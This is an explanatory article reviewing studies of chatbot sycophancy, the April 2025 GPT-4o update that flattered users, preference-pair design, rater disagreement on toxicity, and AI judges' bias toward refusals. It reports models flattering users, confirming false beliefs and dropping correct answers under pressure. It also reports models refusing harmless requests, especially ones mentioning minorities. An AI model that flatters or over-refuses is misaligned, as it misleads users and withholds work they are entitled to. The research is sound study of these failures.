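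The table shows the effect of the flattering version, compared with the critical one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying the supposed source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
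| Willingness to return to the same adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. After criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattery. A preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported two of the three experiments, and the version in *Science* added the one that varied the supposed source. People rated the same advice higher when they thought a human had written it, but that belief didn't change how much flattery affected their judgement.

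People rated the flattering advice higher, but by less than one point on the scale. Its effect on how they saw themselves was roughly twice as large or more. They rated responses individually rather than comparing them side by side. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so the critical chatbot may sometimes have been unfair, and low ratings for unfair criticism wouldn't show that people prefer flattery.

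There was also no neutral version, because Cheng and colleagues had tried one and found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A user who gets the evasive answer about the café, "There are many factors to weigh up", may likewise conclude that the plan is sound, even though the model hasn't said so.

A study also needs a neutral condition to show whether people are drawn to agreement or put off by criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) therefore compares a sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one that presents several perspectives, and in two of its studies adds a third that challenges the user. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares five levels of reply, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", about conflicts at work and in private life. Trust and perceived competence were higher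 for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical or sycophantic ones. People also found the critical replies the least warm. This suggests that many users want some acknowledgement, but not unlimited praise.

### Respectful disagreement can still seem disrespectful

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, the "objective" version, was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful and helpful.

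The instructions had little effect on the models' general knowledge, but a large effect on how often the models answered correctly when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. After repeated challenges, the objective version was still right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On scales from 1 to 5, participants gave the objective version an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with it than with the ordinary version (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26), although it was the version least likely to abandon a correct answer.

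The experiment shows that an instruction to be respectful isn't enough to make disagreement feel respectful. It doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot they know to be wrong, because participants couldn't see those accuracy results and the policy questions have no correct answers. Naveed and Fain point out that they didn't vary agreement and tone separately. The objective version may have been curt, or people may have minded being contradicted however kindly it was done.

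Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already very agreeable. In a second study, 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average and those with the mildly sycophantic version about 7, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by an AI. The emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, so better criticism may not have had much to improve.

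People may also mistake agreement for fairness. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "honest". Similarly, Rathje and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the same experiments, people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but their views became more extreme because of the one-sided facts. An honest chatbot might therefore keep some of the enjoyment by acknowledging the user's effort, and avoid the harm by giving all the facts.

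### Varying tone and agreement separately

To test whether that works, researchers have to vary what the chatbot says independently of how it says it. At least two experiments have done this.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o. The chatbot either adapted its view to the user's or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants rated its authenticity from 1 to 7.

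| Tone | Adapts to the user's view | Keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People found the chatbot more authentic if it kept its own position while complimenting them, or if it changed its position to match theirs while staying neutral in tone. Sun and Wang's explanation is that praise combined with agreement makes people suspicious, while agreement in a neutral tone seems sincere. If so, flattery is most dangerous when it sounds like an impartial assessment, such as "I've checked your figures, and the plan is sound."

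The effect was modest, though, and the difference in tone was hard to notice. In ratings of how complimentary the chatbot was, the complimentary version scored 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. Presenting both sides is also much milder than telling people they're wrong.

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments also varied agreement and tone independently. Each reply took the participant's side or criticized them, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Tone did not significantly affect how people rated the reply's quality, how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Its one clear effect was that agreement raised people's trust in the adviser's integrity less when the tone was warm, which fits Sun and Wang's result.

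For the café, this suggests that a warmer tone won't do much to make an unwelcome verdict popular or to weaken it. But neither experiment included an insulting tone. Sun and Wang deliberately left out hostility because commercial chatbots are designed to avoid it. So there is fairly good evidence comparing flattery with civil honesty, but much less comparing civil and insulting versions of the same honest answer.

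Experiments with fixed replies also don't show how training a model to be warmer affects its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues had a language model rewrite chatbot replies to add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, with instructions to keep every factual detail. They then trained five models on the warmer replies. The trained models' error rates were about 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they more often confirmed users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

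The training replies were meant to be as accurate as before, so the models didn't simply copy errors from them. One possible explanation is that warm people also tend to agree more in the text models learn from, so making a model warmer also makes it more likely to agree. A developer who trains a model to be less harsh could unintentionally make it flatter users, even if none of the training examples contain flattery.

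### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also make a model flatter users by training it to give them more of what they approve of. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", The Decoder reports. OpenAI described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

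OpenAI published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Before the release, automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers at OpenAI felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

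This is the café example on a large scale. The flattering responses weren't toxic, so a toxicity penalty wouldn't have discouraged them, and the measure of user approval favoured them. It's less certain how much the buttons contributed, since OpenAI had made several changes at once and thought that together they might have caused the shift towards flattery.

The preference for flattery may also have influenced developers more directly. According to The Decoder, the former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said that developers had deliberately trained in sycophancy after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality. This is one person's account, but it matches the experiments. People take criticism of themselves harder than criticism of a plan, and developers who see the angry reactions can easily stop them by training the model to flatter.

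### Should a chatbot ever be rude on purpose?

If politeness so easily becomes flattery, one response is to build chatbots that aren't polite. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) object to the common assumption that a good AI system is agreeable, and describe systems that are deliberately disagreeable, confrontational or even rude. Such systems might force users to question their assumptions, make them more resilient, or help them practise setting boundaries with difficult people.

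The argument is strongest when the user needs hostility, because the harsh words are then part of the task, as they are in quotation and satire. Someone preparing to pitch their café to investors might want to rehearse with a rude one, and the rehearsal is useless if a filter makes the imaginary investor considerate. The same goes for practising how to deal with an abusive customer.

It's a weaker case for rude advice. Advice can be confrontational without being rude, and the benefit of questioning one's assumptions seems to come from the confrontation. Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot was polite, and people who used it were much more likely to admit fault than people who got flattery. An insult would have to improve on that result, and it could easily make it worse. Participants found Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot less respectful even though its instructions told it to be respectful,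 and a user who feels attacked may stop reading before the sentence about the rent.

Some people may take civil criticism less seriously, and a user who has ignored three tactful warnings may need a harsher one. But Cai and colleagues drew their ideas from exploratory work and a design workshop, and didn't test whether antagonism helps anyone. They also recognize the risks, and say that designers should attend to consent, context and how they present the system. Consent matters because a user who chooses a "brutal feedback" mode knows that the insults are a style, while someone who didn't ask for them may take them as an honest opinion of their intelligence.

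### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their models should behave, and both treat flattery as a failure. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution covers this mostly under honesty. Claude should be diplomatic without being dishonest, disagree with people when it has good reason to, and avoid empty validation. The constitution also rules out deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or to placate people. By that standard, the evasive answer about the café is both unhelpful and a failure of honesty.

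OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, has a separate rule against sycophancy. The model may adapt its tone to the user's apparent opinion, but not the substance of its answer. When users ask for a critique, it should act as a firm sounding board rather than offer praise. OpenAI bases the rule on what helps the user. Anthropic's rules differ mainly in emphasis, because they also treat avoiding sycophancy as a matter of the model's own honesty.

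Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to give blunt, harsh feedback to a user who wants it, and OpenAI's Model Spec makes a similar exception for users who ask for brutal feedback or a roast. These exceptions are close to Cai and colleagues' condition of consent. Civility is the default, and accuracy is supposed to stay the same when a user turns it off.

A model may not follow its developer's written rules. Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without the remark that the user really liked the piece. When an AI judge saw a difference, the feedback given with the remark was more positive 94.7% of the time. With the objective instructions, the figure fell to 65.2%, still above the 50% expected if the remark made no difference.

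### Preference pairs that reward honest disagreement

If rules and instructions aren't enough, developers can build the distinction between rudeness and criticism into the training data. A reward model learns from the differences between the two responses in each pair.

Suppose that a reward model gives every answer a score with two parts:

score = a · honest + b · civil

Here "honest" is 1 if the answer mentions the loss and 0 if it doesn't, "civil" is 1 for a polite answer and 0 for an insulting one, and training has to find a and b. Now suppose that people compare the insulting answer with the flattering one and choose flattery. The insulting answer scores a and the flattering one scores b, so the choice shows only that b is larger than a. At least two very different reward models would fit:

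| | a | b | Honest and civil | Flattering | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People value honesty but dislike insults more | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Honest and civil |
| People dislike being told about the loss | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Flattering |

Collecting more pairs like this one can't show which is right, because tone and accuracy change together in every pair. A chatbot trained on them may learn to treat politeness and agreement as the same thing.

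Better pairs change one thing at a time:

- **Same accuracy, different tone.** "Only a fool would do this" against "I'd advise against this", each followed by the same sentence about the rent. Choosing the civil answer raises b and leaves a alone.
- **Same tone, different accuracy.** "You've put real care into the menu, but the rent is higher than your forecast sales" against "You've put real care into the menu, and I'm sure it will pay off." Choosing the honest answer raises a and leaves b alone.
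- **A sound plan.** The rent is €1,000 and the forecast is realistic. Here the accurate answer is the encouraging one, and the false criticism should lose.

Without the sound plans, a model could score well by criticizing everything, which is no more honest than praising everything. Answers within a pair should also have similar lengths, or the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher.

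The warmth experiment shows why the pairs about tone aren't enough by themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only the tone of their training replies, but the models still became less accurate. They trained the models to imitate replies, and training on pairs might work differently, but assuming so would be risky. Pairs in which both replies are equally warm and only the accuracy differs train the model directly to keep its verdict when its tone becomes kinder.

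The people choosing between answers need to know which one is accurate, or the second kind of pair will reward flattery. For the café, the developer could show them the rent and the forecast side by side. A simple test after training is to send the same plan twice, once with "I love this idea" and once with "I have my doubts", and check that the chatbot gives the same verdict on the rent.

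## Whose preferences does training follow?

Preference pairs that separate tone from accuracy help only if the labeller chooses the right answer in each pair. The labeller may be a paid rater, a user or another language model, and their judgements differ. The developer's choice of labeller therefore partly determines how blunt the chatbot will be and how often it will refuse.

### Who makes the choice

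A developer who wants to know which of two answers is better can get the judgement from four sources:

- A paid rater follows the developer's instructions and judges an answer to somebody else's question.
- A user votes, or presses a thumbs-up button, on an answer to their own question, usually without instructions.
- A reward model predicts which answer the raters would have chosen, and scores far more responses than they could read.
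- An AI judge is a general language model that compares the answers because a prompt tells it to. Its choices depend on that prompt and on its own earlier training.

A reward model learns the opinions of a few people, such as InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, and those opinions then shape the chatbot's answers to everyone who uses it. The opinions behind an AI judge may come from raters whom another company hired years earlier, and the developer using the judge may not know who they were.

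### Who finds a response toxic?

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies of how people's identities and beliefs affect what they call toxic. More conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Ratings like these may be one reason detoxification damages text in that dialect. DICES, a 2023 dataset for evaluating the safety of chatbot conversations, treated disagreement between raters as useful information.

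In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings. They first asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from an open model without safety filtering, which they sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Each participant rated five responses on five scales, and about three people rated each response.

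In 85% of cases, the people who rated a response did not all give it the same rating. This figure counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings, so it overstates how often they really disagreed. The same person could also rate a response as both emotionally aware and toxic, which happened with 21% of the responses rated emotionally aware.

The next table shows the significant differences between groups. An odds ratio below 1 means the first group tended to give lower ratings than the second.

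| Rating | Groups compared | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men and women | 0.82 |
| Stereotypical bias | Men and women | 0.79 |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives and liberals | 1.27 |
| Emotional awareness | Black and White participants | 1.44 |
| Sensitivity and openness | Conservatives and liberals | 1.28 |
| Sensitivity and openness | Black and White participants | 1.58 |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | 0.59 |

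Ali and colleagues say the first row shows that men rated responses "18% less toxic", but the 18% is a difference in odds. If 40% of women agree that a response is toxic, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.82 gives odds of 0.55 for men, so about 35% of men would agree.

Raters' politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to their toxicity ratings. This doesn't contradict *Annotators with Attitudes*, because that study used posts to test attitudes to race, while these responses were about gender. Which groups disagree presumably depends on whom the text insults.

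People in the same group disagreed a lot too. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group the researchers compared. It is therefore hard to predict what a user will find toxic from knowing that they are a woman or a conservative.

### How a majority vote hides a minority

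Developers often turn several ratings into one label by majority vote. Suppose ten people, seven under 60 and three older, rate three answers to a question about hiring staff for a café.

| Answer | Under 60 who find it toxic | Older raters who find it toxic | Majority label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't hire anyone over 60. They can't keep up." | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | not toxic | 0.3 |
| "You'll need three damn good waiters." | 2 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not toxic | 0.3 |
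| "Only a fool would open with two waiters." | 4 of 7 | 2 of 3 | toxic | 0.6 |

Every older rater objects to the first answer, but it gets the same label it would have if nobody had objected. The average shows that some raters objected, but not that they all belonged to the group the answer insults, so it still doesn't distinguish the first answer from the second.

The label affects what the chatbot learns. Suppose the first answer has a preference score of 1.9, and a fairer one, "Hire people who can stand for a full shift", scores 1.7 and offends nobody. The developer subtracts λ · T for toxicity. With the majority label, T is 0 for both answers, so the first one scores higher however large λ is. With the average, the first answer's T is 0.3, and the fairer answer scores higher once λ exceeds 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. With the rating of the group that objects most, the first answer's T is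 1, and λ only has to exceed 0.2.

Following the most offended group's ratings protects minorities best, but in a group of three raters, one person's mood can change the result by a third. And if a developer divides raters into enough groups, almost anything, including honest criticism, will offend at least one of them.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness raised models' emotional awareness scores about 5 points more than training on conservatives' ratings did. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar.

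How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's opinion | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains information that a majority vote discards. The amount of data may also have helped, since keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as using one label per response, and requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the responses. But averaging the ratings also leaves one label per response, and it worked almost as well as keeping them all, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the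 whole explanation.

A finer rating scale also helped. Training on the five-point ratings reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers converted the ratings to two options, probably because two options don't distinguish someone who finds a response slightly rude from someone who finds it vile.

All of these scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgements. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time, but a check this small can't show whether its judgements match some groups' better than others'. If GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness much as White liberals do, models trained on their ratings will get higher scores for that reason alone. The experiment shows that a group's ratings change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the group likes the change, because the researchers didn't ask, for example, whether women preferred the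 model trained on women's ratings.

### When both options are bad

Even when raters agree, their choice can mislead a reward model if both responses are bad. This is a problem in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (Bai et al.), where each "harmless" response is just whichever of two replies to a provocation a crowdworker found less harmful.

For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2025) read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations with these "harmless" responses and sorted them into three categories.

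| What the "harmless" response did | Share |
|---|---|
| Declined for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Answered harmfully, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

The crowdworkers may have chosen sensibly every time, since nonsense is less harmful than a racist answer. But a model trained on these choices can learn to act confused. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on the full dataset, the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, including apologies for not understanding the question. When they trained GPT-2 on only the helpful half, the word appeared in 0.1%.

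The crowdworkers also had no definition of harm. Some asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the chatbot would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Many of the provocations were about minorities, so words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless half of the dataset, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful half.

To see whether this imbalance affects refusals, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the helpful half, the full dataset, and a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. They tested the models on XSTest. Each cell below gives the refusal rate for harmless prompts, followed by the rate for harmful ones.

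| Training data | GPT-2 large | Pythia 2.8B | OPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 1.4% | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Full dataset | 33.7% / 61.2% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 26.0% / 62.5% |
| Without identity terms | 23.2% / 49.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The researchers also took XSTest's prompts about discrimination and inserted each identity term in turn. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that used "young" and 20% of those that used "older". Training meant to prevent abuse had also taught the model to avoid discussing the people targeted by that abuse.

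Removing the prompts with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for nearly all of these groups, which supports the explanation. But it also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, so deleting those prompts isn't a complete solution. Harmless questions about the same groups, with good answers, would be a natural addition to the training data.

The percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots because Chehbouni and colleagues deliberately chose models without much earlier safety training. They also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can catch confused replies. Half of the 100 papers they surveyed mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers often treat this trade-off as an unavoidable consequence of safety, even though poor data causes part of it. Faulty data may also explain part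 of the conflict in Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models, which were trained on this dataset.

### AI judges are kinder to refusals

Replacing the crowdworkers with an AI judge would avoid some careless ratings but introduce different preferences. Pasch compared AI judges' choices with users' choices on the Chatbot Arena pairs from his first study. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B read each prompt and both responses, without the models' names, and chose the better response or a tie.

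| Response | Judge | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Users | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ordinary answer | GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 9% | 51% |
| Ordinary answer | Llama 3 70B | 50% | 47% | 3% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |
| Ethical refusal | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Ethical refusal | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 32% |
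| Technical refusal | Users | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Technical refusal | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often with GPT-4o as with users. Some of this increase comes from the model judges calling fewer ties than users did, which raised the win rate of every kind of response. In the last column, which removes that effect, ethical refusals rise from 14% with users to 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama, while technical refusals barely change.

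Ordinary answers and technical refusals tied 22 to 25 points less often when GPT-4o judged them than when users did, and the difference was split roughly equally between wins and losses. Ethical refusals tied 22 points less often, but practically all of the difference went to wins. Pairs of two ethical refusals can't explain this, because choosing between them adds one loss for every win. GPT-4o must therefore have favoured ethical refusals over other kinds of response.

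Pasch also adjusted for the length of each response, its similarity to the prompt and the kind of response it competed against. The table shows how many percentage points a refusal reduced the chance of winning by after these adjustments.

| Judge | Ethical refusal | Technical refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Users | −32 | −20 |
| GPT-4o | −12 | −20 |
| Llama 3 70B | −23 | −29 |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges penalised technical refusals more. Pasch calls this a "moderation bias". He suggests that developers train their models to favour safe behaviour, so the models also favour it when they act as judges. This explanation is plausible, but he didn't examine how either judge was trained.

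Arena users may also be less forgiving of ethical refusals than AI judges because they are voting on answers to their own questions and may feel accused. Paid raters, like AI judges, would be reading someone else's question and might be just as forgiving. The gap between users and AI judges could therefore depend partly on whether the judge made the request. Having paid raters judge the same pairs would separate the two explanations.

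### When the judge supplies the reward

The judges' leniency matters more when a developer uses their choices for training. Suppose that a chatbot refuses 10% of borderline requests, and that a developer trains it with RLHF on one of these sets of choices. With β = 1 in the earlier formula for the best solution, and a Bradley–Terry reward, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by its wins divided by its losses. (This treats the opponent as an ordinary answer, which wasn't always true in the Arena.)

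- With the users' choices, the factor is 8 / 51, or 0.16. The refusal rate falls from 10% to 1.7%.
- With GPT-4o's choices, the factor is 31 / 50, or 0.62. The refusal rate falls to 6.4%.

So training on an AI judge's preferences wouldn't necessarily make refusals more common overall, but in this example it leaves almost four times as many as training on users' preferences would. Refusals would become more common on prompts where the judge prefers the refusal and users prefer the answer. If the developer also tests the chatbot with an AI judge, the extra refusals will look like an improvement, and the finished chatbot may later serve as a judge itself. Pasch warns of this feedback loop but didn't train a model to test it.

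The users aren't necessarily right. They may vote against a refusal that protects somebody else, and Pasch leaves open whether users or judges assess refusals better. He points out that refusals can be essential when the user may be a child. Many of the refusals in the Arena data were probably unnecessary, but the judge study doesn't report results for dangerous and harmless requests separately. We therefore can't tell whether the judges favour refusals only for dangerous requests, which would be useful, or also for harmless ones such as jokes, which would make the chatbot worse without protecting anyone.

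### Do newer judges have the same bias?

The closest thing to a replication with models newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3 is *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the responses in 27,734 pairs that people had already judged. They then used a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two responses, such as answering a request instead of refusing it. After adjusting for length, they estimated how much each difference changed a response's chance of being chosen.

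When a response fulfilled an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing, the effect on its win rate was about six points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude as judges than with people. For requests that were only potentially sensitive, the effect was about four points lower with Claude than with people, and the other two judges were closer to people. The preference for refusals thus seems to persist in some newer judges, and its size depends on the judge and the type of request.

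These gaps look much smaller than Pasch's, but the two studies measured different things. Pasch classified individual responses as refusals. Wedgwood and colleagues grouped pairs by a difference their network had found, and some of those pairs may contain only a hint of a refusal. They also left out prompts with one correct answer. Giving Pasch's original pairs to current models would be easy and would show directly whether the bias has shrunk.

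Using several AI judges may not remove their bias toward ethical refusals. The three judge models agreed with each other about 82% of the time but with people only about 70% of the time. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of refusals, uses judges from two model families to limit bias from shared safety training. That is a sensible precaution, but Pasch's judges also came from two companies, and both favoured ethical refusals. Layout can also distort the scores. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), AI judges prefer responses with headings and lists, and models may format refusals differently from answers.

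### Personal settings or one standard?

If people disagree about what is toxic, a developer could let each user choose what to filter. *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction* (Florea, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a crime writer who accepts violent descriptions but not insults about identity. A teacher who uses the same chatbot with young students may want much stricter filtering of violence and swearing.

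Training a separate model for every user would be expensive, so Florea changed only the prompt, using two methods. One adds a safety instruction and three examples, chosen for the kind of toxicity that bothers the user most. The other uses a second model to rewrite the prompt to suit the user's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity.

Florea used prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses, and compared each new response with the one the user had rated highest. The distance between the two is the average difference over six Perspective scores. If they differ by 0.30 for profanity and match on the other five scores, the distance is 0.05. The distance also grows when the new response is politer than the user's favourite, which is right for people who like blunt answers.

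| Model | Method | Reduction in distance | Responses that got closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Added examples | 51% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewritten prompt | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Added examples | 31% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Rewritten prompt | 16% | 53% |

The users never saw the new responses, so the thesis doesn't show that they would like them. The main comparison is with the unchanged prompt, so part of the gain may come from the general safety instruction, which was the same for everyone. Both methods also lowered accuracy on knowledge questions in some settings.

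More seriously, rewriting can reverse a user's opinion. When a user wrote that gay people shouldn't get married, the rewriting model changed the prompt to say that marriage should be available to everyone, so the chatbot would have responded to an opinion the user doesn't hold. A neutral question about the arguments over same-sex marriage would have removed the hostility without attributing the opposite view to the user.

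Letting users choose their own settings seems better than guessing their preferences from their gender or politics, because people in the same group disagree so much. But these settings, like an adjustable balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, are better suited to handling rudeness than harm to others, because the person harmed may not control them. For example, if a chatbot advises a café owner against hiring anyone over 60, an older waiter who doesn't get the job as a result can't change the owner's settings.

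A gentler setting could also make the chatbot flatter users again, so developers should check that it gives the same verdict on a café plan at every setting. The limits on harm to others and the standard of accuracy should be the same for everyone.

Most users will probably never open the settings, so developers also need a good default for tone. Ali and colleagues' results give some reason to base that default on all the raters' judgements, or at least their average, instead of a majority vote.
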